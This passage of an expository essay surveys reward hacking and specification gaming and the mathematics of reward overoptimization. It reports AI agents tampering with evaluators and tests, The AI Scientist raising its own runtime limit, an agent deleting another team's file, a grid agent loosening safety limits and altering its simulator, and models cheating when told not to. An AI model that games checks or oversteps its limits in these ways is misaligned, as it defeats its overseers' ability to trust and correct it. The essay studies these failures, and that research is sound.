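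In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and became zero, so the simulator recorded a very gentle landing.

These exploits need one or two lucky changes. Blind search can also find complicated exploits if the score rewards each step. Suppose an exploit takes six particular edits, each with a chance of one in 32. The chance of making all six at once is one in 2³⁰. If each correct edit raises the score and the search keeps it, finding all six takes about 192 tries on average. The letter lock opened quickly for the same reason, because correct letters stayed in place. The edits are blind, but the scores determine which candidates the search edits next.

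Organisms can even recognize a test without understanding what a test is. Charles Ofria wanted to study digital organisms that could not evolve to copy themselves faster. His system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates still began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but certain tasks sped up copying, and organisms evolved that performed them only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that copied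 itself faster than its ancestors.

Blind search has one advantage in finding exploits: it isn't limited to what people think is worth trying. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used evolution to design a circuit that would produce a steady 25 kHz signal without the capacitors such a circuit normally needs. Some of the evolved circuits used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. The score rewarded any output, and the radio signals were stable enough over the two milliseconds that the test sampled. A search guided by knowledge of electronics would probably not have proposed a radio for this task.

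### Exploits that knowledge brings within reach

*AI Finds A Way* gathers 26 cases from machine learning, 16 of them newly documented. Dharna and colleagues argue that *foundation models*, large networks trained on broad data, do not remove such failures and can "supercharge" them.

Their best evidence is a case from NetHack, a dungeon game. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. Researchers had a language model judge which events in the game looked like progress, trained a reward model on its judgements, and used that to train an agent. The agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts, far more than earlier methods, but it mostly stayed on the first level, where it hunted and ate a particular monster that made its character hallucinate. Hallucination makes every monster change its appearance at random. The task's check looked only for the Oracle's symbol next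 to the agent, so the agent passed when a nearby monster eventually took on that symbol.

Agents trained by earlier methods had not found this exploit. The researchers suspected that the language model's judgements of progress led the agent to explore more of the game, including its rarer mechanics. If so, the second row of the table above is too optimistic, because those judgements made the exploit easier to reach even though they were about the game and not the check.

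In a second case, called ACES, the evaluator was a language model. One model wrote programming puzzles meant to exercise given skills, and another read each puzzle and labelled the skills it required. The goal was to fill an archive with puzzles covering every combination of skills. In a run that started from only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments to simple code, naming skills the code didn't use, such as tree traversal. The labeller copied these skills into its labels, and the archive filled with mislabelled puzzles. Hiding the comments from the labeller solved the problem.

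A model that has just read a request for a tree-traversal puzzle will often write a comment saying that the puzzle involves tree traversal, whether or not it does. Dharna and colleagues describe this as lying, but the exploit may have been common from the start simply because it resembles normal writing. Random edits to code would almost never produce such a comment.

Knowledge can also steer a search away from an exploit. In Minecraft, a player who clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment sees the item appear without having made it. The item is useless, but the reward function in an OpenAI experiment counted it. An agent that had first learned from a wide range of human play used this exploit. Another, trained further on only the first few minutes of human games, did not. The researchers' explanation was that the second agent was better at making real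 basic tools, so its h, in the notation above, was higher. An agent that can make real tools can also use them to earn later rewards, which the useless copies would prevent.

These cases show that guided search can reach exploits that earlier searches missed. They don't establish that foundation models make exploitation more frequent, because people remember and submit the surprising cases.

#### Searching for programs

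The informed proposer in the worked example resembles FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. In 2023 it produced the largest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound for the cap set problem, which is to find the most points one can choose in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the language models had no advanced knowledge of the problem; the knowledge they did have was of code.

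Knowledge of code also helps with attacks on an evaluator written in code. Novikov listed programs that changed their own input arguments, returned complex numbers where the scorer expected ordinary ones, or returned identical vectors that triggered special cases in the scoring. Others guessed the names of functions in the libraries they had loaded. Random letters would match a given eight-letter name about once in 200 billion tries, but a language model can often guess it because programmers name things in predictable ways. One program found where the evaluator kept the correct answer in memory and changed that answer to make it easier to match.

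GenProg had also interfered with the correct answers, by deleting the files, so the blind and the guided search found similar exploits. Both also faced limits on running time. GenProg's programs slept, which used no processor time. The AI Scientist, a system of language models that carries out machine-learning research, hit a two-hour limit and edited the code to allow four hours. Sleeping exploited a gap in how the limit was measured, whereas the edit changed the limit itself, which is easy to find for a proposer that can read the code.

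#### Seeing someone else's exploit

Showing an exploit to some agents and not to others measures the effect of knowledge more directly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) let agents see a record of their teammates' work in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

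This may be partly because agents imitate what seems to be allowed. When agents saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. But in experiments that changed only the label, most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected. The effect carried over to new problems where no earlier work was visible. On these, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. So catching an exploit and leaving it in a shared log can make it more common.

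### Knowledge of the world and information about the goal

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* presents a model in which an agent needs knowledge to bring about the worst outcomes. A designer writes an objective that scores outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them. The agent learns its environment completely, so it knows how likely every outcome is under every policy. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected score.

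The model compares the result with two baselines. An *uninformed policy* contains no information about the environment or the goal. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained network falls over and stays there, which is useless but harmless. An *uninformed objective* contains no information about the goal, but the agent pursuing it still knows the environment. A superintelligent robot that maximized the output of an untrained network would rearrange the world into an arbitrary state, and very few such states are good for people. The paper calls a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between these baselines.

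Its practical example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. The objective counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to get even one code change accepted.

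#### The information bound

How much must the objective reveal about the goal to prevent catastrophe? The paper works through a special case in which each outcome is good (V = 1) with probability q and otherwise worthless (V = 0), independently of the others. In any given environment, each outcome is attainable with probability a. For the agent to achieve an average value of s, where s is greater than q, the information that the proxy U carries about V must be at least

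$$I(V;U) \ge \frac{1}{a}\left[s\log_2\frac{s}{q} + (1-s)\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-q}\right] \text{ bits.}$$

To see why, imagine the outcomes sorted at random into 1/a groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the outcome the proxy ranks highest has to be good in many of the groups. An outcome picked arbitrarily from a group is good with probability q. Raising that probability to s takes at least the number of bits in the square brackets for each group, and these bits add up because the groups are independent. The general theorem allows values between −1 and 1 and replaces q with a slightly larger quantity.

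Suppose one outcome in a million is good, each is attainable with a probability of one in a billion, and the threshold is 0.5. The bracketed expression is then 9 bits, and the bound is 9 billion bits. A pairwise comparison supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 9 billion comparisons. But 9 billion bits is only about 1.1 gigabytes, much less than the text used to train a large language model, though only some of that text is about what people want.

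The paper suggests far larger figures for the coding agent, supposing that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But the number of bits needed to pick out a good outcome depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on the length of a full description. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the bound reaches that size for each group only if q is about 2 to the power of minus 8 trillion or smaller.

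#### Objections to the assumptions

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about the value of any other. The paper acknowledges this and extends the result to known categories of outcomes, where all outcomes in a category have the same value. It argues that the bound can remain huge if similar outcomes are about equally attainable. But the size of the bound also depends on the number of categories. If a thousand categories cover all outcomes, the agent can reach at least one of them with a probability of at least 1/1,000, because every policy leads to some outcome. The factor 1/a is then at most 1,000. If one category in a hundred is good and the threshold is 0.5, the bound cannot exceed about 2,300 bits.

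The theorem also assumes that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to how good it is. This is doubtful because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves, and many of the easiest outcomes to reach are close to the world as it is now.

The model assumes that uninformed policies are harmless. This assumption is reasonable when harm requires many coordinated steps, as with the robot on the floor. It would be less reasonable if the coding agent directly controlled the grid's switches, since flipping them at random could cause a blackout.

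Blind search can still produce an informed policy. The edits are random, but the scores carry information about the environment, and selection passes that information on to the result. Feldt's braking software depended on exactly how the simulator handled large numbers, although the search that generated it started with no information about this.

Finally, the agent in the theorem perfectly optimizes an objective fixed in advance. The paper notes that designers can instead update the objective as they watch the agent, and that a trained system with frozen parameters isn't explicitly optimizing such an objective when it acts. The paper also proves that, however little information the designer can supply, optimizing some proxy to some strength does better on average than the best uninformed policy. This holds provided that policies that look equally good beforehand are not in fact equally good,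 and this result doesn't show how to find the right strength.

### Knowing an exploit and using it

An agent can know about an exploit and not use it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

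GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available, so its low rate is unlikely to come from ignorance and more likely to come from differences in training. But the test counts only the cheating it detects, so a model that hid its cheating well would also score low.

A model can know that an action is prohibited and still take it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Britain's AI Security Institute used a language model to monitor cybersecurity tests for cheating, and regards the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

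Instructions can change a model's behavior without removing its knowledge. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test system. One possible reason is that models can learn which methods exist from a list of forbidden ones.

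A low cheating rate gives less protection when somebody draws many samples and keeps the one with the best score. If a model cheats in 0.8% of runs on a task, a hundred independent runs have about a 55% chance of including at least one cheat. If the evaluator scores that run above the honest ones, best-of-100 will select it.

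## Reward overoptimization under best-of-n, policy gradients and direct preference training

Best-of-100 can select a cheat only if the policy already cheats occasionally, whereas training can turn a rare cheat into a common one. Chatbot developers use both approaches, and both usually start from pairs of answers to a prompt, labeled with which answer a judge considered better. How developers use these pairs affects how the chatbot's behavior goes wrong.

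With best-of-n, developers train a reward model on the preference pairs but don't update the policy. The reward model scores only answers from the base policy, which often generated the answers in the pairs too.

Policy-gradient training uses the same kind of reward model but changes the policy. The trainer samples an answer y to a prompt x and updates the parameters:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\bigl(r(x,y)-b\bigr)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

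Here π_θ(y|x) is the policy's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, r is the answer's score and b is the average score for the prompt. Each update makes answers that score above b more likely and those that score below it less likely. The next answers come from the updated policy, so as training continues, the reward model scores answers less and less like those it was trained on.

Direct preference methods fit the policy to the pairs with no separate reward model. The best known is DPO, short for direct preference optimization. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, summarize how it works. It starts from exponential tilting, the ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, in which the new policy π is proportional to π_ref·e^(r/β). Here π_ref is the base policy and β is the strength of the penalty.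 Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + c(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. If the judge preferred y_w to y_l, the difference in reward is the margin

$$m = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

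and DPO adjusts the policy to minimize −log σ(m) over all the pairs. The trainer never samples a new answer, and the pairs stay the same throughout.

Training also changes what a later best-of-n search can find. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a coding model by reinforcement learning, using the fraction of tests passed as the reward. The model's chance of solving a contest problem in one attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but its chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%, probably because its answers had become less varied.

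### The 2022 measurements

Measuring overoptimization requires the true value of many answers, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold-model score as preferred. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO (a common policy-gradient algorithm), and scored the results with the gold model.

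The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fitted the gold score R well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha-\beta\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{D_{KL}}.$$

The divergence is measured from the base policy, whose average gold score is set to zero. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains diminish. Both coefficients differ between the two methods and between reward models. This β is not DPO's penalty strength.

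The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The extrapolation was modest in d, which rose only from 2.4 to 3.2. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold for very small changes, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

Setting the slopes to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β) and has a height of α²/(4β). (One of the paper's captions mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the height.) For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and has a height of βe^(α/β − 1). The table uses illustrative coefficients, not the paper's, with α = 0.8 for best-of-n, α = 0.5 for reinforcement learning, and β = 0.2 for both. Gold scores are in standard deviations.

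| KL (nats) | Answers needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 147 | 0.80 (peak) | 0.72 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | −0.42 | 0.90 (peak) |
| 100 | – | – | 0.39 |

Best-of-n is preferable to reinforcement learning at 4 nats but not at 9. Best-of-n also takes a lot of computing to overoptimize. Drawing 22,000 answers instead of 147 would lose a quarter of the gain and use 150 times as much computing.

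Gao and colleagues similarly found that reinforcement learning peaked, and then declined, at a much higher KL than best-of-n. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows roughly with log n, while that of their reinforcement-learning runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They concluded that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning at first gained less gold score for the same rise in the proxy and later reached a higher peak. This comparison works only because both methods used the same reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) shows why it would fail across different ones. In best-of-n runs with up to 405 answers, the standard reward model gave its chosen answers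 the highest proxy scores of the three models tested, but those answers had the lowest gold scores.

The main runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy's proxy score at a given KL divergence rose, but its gold score did not measurably improve. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping early would have done. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

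Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size of reward model, but β fell as size increased, so larger models mainly postponed the decline. With the illustrative coefficients, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raises the peak gold score from 0.90 to 1.55.

Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes tested, reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but it did not overoptimize sooner.

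Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart failure, in which the reward model scores answers unlike those it was trained on. Independent normal noise in the proxy would not explain the fall, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy. The extremal explanation suits reinforcement learning better than best-of-n, which only chooses among answers sampled from the base policy. In best-of-n, proxy errors that are heavy-tailed or depend on answer quality could also make the gold score fall.

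### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found similar curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the share of the models' summaries it preferred replaced the gold score.

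For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse. Overfitting to repeated examples can't explain this decline, because the models had not yet seen any pair twice.

The smallest model moved furthest from its base policy and overoptimized almost at once. The largest moved and overoptimized least, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Model size mattered here, whereas policy size made little difference in the 2022 experiments. One likely reason is that a direct preference method uses the same network as both policy and reward model. Enlarging it also enlarges the proxy, and larger proxies had helped in 2022.

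The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the curves, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. But the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well, so the fit doesn't show whether direct preference training behaves more like reinforcement learning or more like best-of-n.

Answer length was only part of the problem. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, the win rate still rose and then fell. They also found that a DPO or SLiC model's accuracy at ranking the answers in the pairs had little or no relation to the quality of its own summaries. A developer watching the ranking accuracy could therefore miss the decline.

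#### What the pairs leave undetermined

They attribute this to the pairs, which leave most of the policy unconstrained. Imagine a prompt with three possible answers, which the base policy gives equally often. Two judges compare the first two answers and disagree. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy gives those two equally often, however often it gives the third. A policy that gives each of them 50% of the time has the same loss as one that gives each 0.5% of the time and the third answer 99% of the time, even though no one has judged the third answer.

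In ordinary reinforcement learning, the KL penalty would measure the first of these policies as 0.41 nats from the base policy and the second as 1.04 nats. DPO's loss is derived from the same penalty, but it depends only on the answers in the preference pairs.

This argument shows only that bad solutions exist. To test whether training finds them, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences of actions. With all three methods, the network came to give substantial probability to sequences outside the comparison, while both sequences in it became less likely. A reward model trained on a few pairs is just as unconstrained, but its errors do harm only when an optimizer finds them. With a direct preference method, the errors are already in the policy's probabilities.

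The methods differ in what they do once a pair has a comfortable margin:

| Method | Loss for a pair | Effect on a large margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | Keeps pushing it up, ever more weakly |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | Stops pushing once it reaches 1 |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | Pulls it back towards 1 |

IPO was the least prone to overoptimization. Its loss raises the margin when it is below a target value and lowers it when it is above. SLiC's loss only stops raising the margin once it reaches 1, and SLiC performed much like DPO. This suggests that IPO's advantage comes at least partly from lowering margins that overshoot the target, not just from ceasing to raise them.

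Lee and colleagues later tried to improve the penalty by loosening it for pairs where a looser penalty would separate the two answers more clearly, and tightening it where a tighter one would. Their method did better than most direct preference methods on general chatbot tests and improved more for a given KL divergence. It still learns only from the fixed pairs, so it adds no judgements about other answers.

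### How much the comparisons limit the gain

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the amount of preference data affected their proxies. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance, and beyond that more comparisons helped. Using four times as many different comparisons helped considerably, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

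Aouad and colleagues studied this question with newer and larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A 4-billion-parameter chatbot wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

For the smallest proxy, this peak was nearly linear in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons (R² = 0.992). A line in log M fit almost as well (0.990), while lines in √M and M fit much worse (0.803 and 0.571). √(log M) fit statistically better than log M only for the two larger proxies. Returns diminish quickly under either fit. Under the √(log M) fit, half the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons is reached by about 10,000.

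The researchers collected 300 comparisons for every prompt and increased M by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the wider range of prompts rather than the larger number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues also replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting. They weighted each of the 8,192 answers in proportion to e^(βr), where r is the answer's proxy score and β now sets how strongly the weights favour high scores, and computed the weighted average gold score. The fits were almost as good as for best-of-n. With the 4-billion-parameter proxy, for example, R² was 0.970 for tilting and 0.972 for best-of-n.

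The experiment uses tilting as a stand-in for reinforcement learning and doesn't train a policy. Both methods choose among the same answers from the base policy, and reweighting 8,192 answers can't take the KL divergence beyond log 8,192, or about 9 nats. The results therefore suggest that the effect of preference data doesn't depend much on how a developer filters a fixed pool, but the effect may differ for a policy that produces new answers as it learns.

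Noisy labels make the test more realistic. When the researchers drew labels at random according to the difference in gold score, about a third of them changed. The same relationship held, but R² fell to around 0.95 for the two proxies they tested. In the 2022 experiments, the gold model's labels always agreed with its scores, so those experiments provide little evidence about judges who make random mistakes.

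### When best-of-n keeps improving

The 2022 formula for best-of-n always has a peak if β is positive. Later studies often find a peak, but not always. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain why for problems with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. The average scores of the two groups matter most when there are few answers, but the spread matters more when there are many, because the group with more variable scores produces more extreme ones.

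Suppose the scores are normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy at first rises with n and eventually falls towards zero. Approximating the best of n by √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, the wrong answers catch up when

$$(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)\sqrt{2\ln n} = \mu_c-\mu_w, \quad\text{or}\quad \ln n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

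Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, n* is about 3,000. If theirs is 1.5, n* is about 7. These figures are rough because √(2 ln n) overstates the expected maximum. With more accurate maxima and equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the expected top score among wrong answers overtakes that among correct ones at about 18,000 of each when the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25. If correct answers score higher on average and vary at least as much as wrong ones, more answers keep helping.

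Yano and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule that doesn't require labels for which answers are correct. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores, treats the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops sampling near n*. If the reward model scores wrong answers higher on average, the rule will swap the two groups.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as n grew, while a more pessimistic way of scoring answers kept it rising. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the win rate in pairwise comparisons instead of average reward, and finds that best-of-n is still open to exploitation.

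#### Choosing less greedily

One remedy is *soft best-of-n*, which picks among the n answers at random but favours those with higher scores. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, using small proxies trained on up to 80,000 comparisons. When the gold model's score under ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, soft selection could reach the peak and stay there. Some proxies' scores differed so much from the gold model's that any selection lowered the gold score, and it was best to ignore those proxies. Tuning the method requires true scores for a sample of answers, so a developer must first obtain some reliable judgements.

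Aminian and colleagues found, in theory and in experiments, that softer selection helps most when the proxy is poor. This is consistent with the planning example, where some plans were overrated. Best-of-n always picks a badly overrated answer if it scores highest, while soft selection sometimes picks other high-scoring answers instead.

#### Robots with a faulty simulator

The same methods are now used to steer robots. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a policy propose up to 75 short movement sequences for a simulated robot. A second simulator predicted each sequence's outcome and scored it for safety and progress. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence, and the process repeated. The researchers put errors into the second simulator, such as wrong object positions or an arm that responded too strongly.

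| Selection, 60 tasks | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, faulty simulators | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Averaged over all tasks and errors, choosing among 75 candidates still helped, but much less than it would have with an accurate simulator. On some tasks, having more candidates lowered the success rate. The robot successfully handed over a can of soda in five out of ten runs with five candidates, but in only one out of ten with 75. The researchers picked out these tasks because they showed the effect, and ten runs are too few to say much about any one task.

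A test on saved decisions gives a more reliable result. Khattar and colleagues let the robot choose only movements that the simulator predicted to be safe, yet the number of decisions that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. A stricter safety filter would not have helped, because it relied on the same faulty predictions. With the best setting tried for each of the three kinds of error, soft selection raised safe completions by about four points for two kinds and by one point for the third.

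### What comes from the optimizer and what from the data

In the 2022 experiments, best-of-n and reinforcement learning used the same reward models, base policy and gold model. Reinforcement learning's larger KL and higher peak gold score therefore came from the optimizer. The relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar under both methods, probably because they shared reward models trained on the same comparisons.

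DPO and IPO learned from the same preference pairs, so the difference between their results comes from the loss. The heights and positions of the peaks in the 2022 and 2024 studies can't be compared because the studies used different tasks, models and judges. None of the experiments described here ran best-of-n, reinforcement learning and DPO on the same set of comparisons.

DPO uses a different loss from policy-gradient training, and it never learns from the policy's own new answers. *Online* preference training helps separate the effects of these two differences, because it keeps preference-based updates but collects comparisons between answers that the current policy writes. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which online training often did better than training on fixed pairs. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) suggests that this is because new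 answers expose ranking mistakes that a fixed set of pairs can hide. If so, part of DPO's weakness comes from its data rather than its loss.

Reinforcement learning also benefits from fresh data. Its reward model sees new answers throughout training, but nobody checks the scores unless somebody collects new judgements. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of retraining the reward model on new judgements between rounds. Suppose the policy covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each and unchanged coefficients. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

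$$R = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

With the illustrative coefficients, four rounds instead of one would raise the gold score at 20 nats from 0.90 to 2.14. This estimate is probably too optimistic because it assumes that distances in successive rounds add up and that each new round starts with the same quick gains. The researchers expected it to break down with many rounds. But it shows why fresh judgements can help more than a better stopping rule, which can only preserve the gain at the existing peak.

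Best-of-n depends less on fresh judgements because it always samples from the same base policy, but a developer can still improve the reward model with comparisons between the answers it scores highest. The mistakes that decide a best-of-1,000 choice involve roughly the top-scoring thousandth of answers, which random pairs from the base policy would rarely include.

### Artificial judges and weak policies

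A gold model is convenient because it can score millions of answers, but its scores can be wrong. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The proxy's top choice among ten answers was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Its top choice among 30,000 was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored higher, at 0.55. The gold curve for this question would therefore show an improvement, even though most people would consider the potholes answer a mistake.

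The gold model and the proxies in 2022 also came from the same family of language models. If they had the same flaws, the gold score would not have reflected some overoptimization that a person would have noticed. Aouad and colleagues reduced this problem by using different model families for the two roles, but they too had no human judges. GPT-4's preferences in the DPO experiments have the same weakness. Human labels would add another source of error, because people sometimes choose answers that only look right.

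The policies in the 2022 and 2024 studies were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters. The regular curves in those studies may not hold for current models, which are far more capable and often train on long tasks with automatic tests.

Gao and colleagues said that their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their formulas might fail for policies that could. The later experiments on DPO, tilting and best-of-n didn't test such a policy either. The smooth curves come from averaging many small mistakes over many prompts. A policy that worked out which errors the proxy misses could change its behaviour on all those prompts at once, and a curve fitted to its earlier scores would not predict the change.

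## Which exploits reinforcement learning can discover

Reinforcement learning can reward an exploit only after the policy has used it. If the policy never tries an exploit, that exploit's score never enters a policy-gradient update, no matter how much the proxy overrates it.

Suppose the policy uses an exploit in each answer with probability p, and the trainer draws N answers per update. The chance that at least one of them uses the exploit is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table uses 10,000 answers per update and assumes that p stays the same until the exploit is first drawn.

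| Probability of the exploit | Chance of drawing it in one update | Chance of drawing it in 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | practically certain |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

Best-of-n has the same limit, but it starts again from the base policy with every prompt, while a training run keeps part of what it gains from each sample.

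### A long flat stretch, then a fast rise

A single draw rarely makes an exploit common. To see how its probability grows, suppose the policy has an adjustable number θᵢ for each option i and chooses that option with probability πᵢ, which is e^θᵢ divided by the sum of these terms over all options. When the trainer draws option j, with reward rⱼ, the update changes θᵢ in proportion to (rⱼ − b)(1[i=j] − πᵢ). Here b is the average reward, and 1[i=j] is 1 if i and j are the same option and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all possible draws gives

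$$\sum_j \pi_j(r_j-b)\bigl(\mathbf{1}[i=j]-\pi_i\bigr) = \pi_i(r_i-b)-\pi_i\sum_j\pi_j(r_j-b) = \pi_i(r_i-b).$$

The last sum is zero because b is the average reward. The expected gradient on an exploit is therefore p·A, where p is the exploit's probability and A is its *advantage*, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average.

A small p slows growth twice over. It makes the expected change in θ small, and any given change in θ then adds little to a small probability. For a rare exploit, each update adds about ηA·p² to p, which means that 1/p falls by about ηA. With ηA = 1 at the start, an exploit that begins at one in a million develops like this:

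| Updates | Probability of the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 500,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 990,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 999,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 2 |

The rise from 1% to 99% takes about 220 updates, so someone watching the run would notice no change for nearly all of it, then a sudden one.

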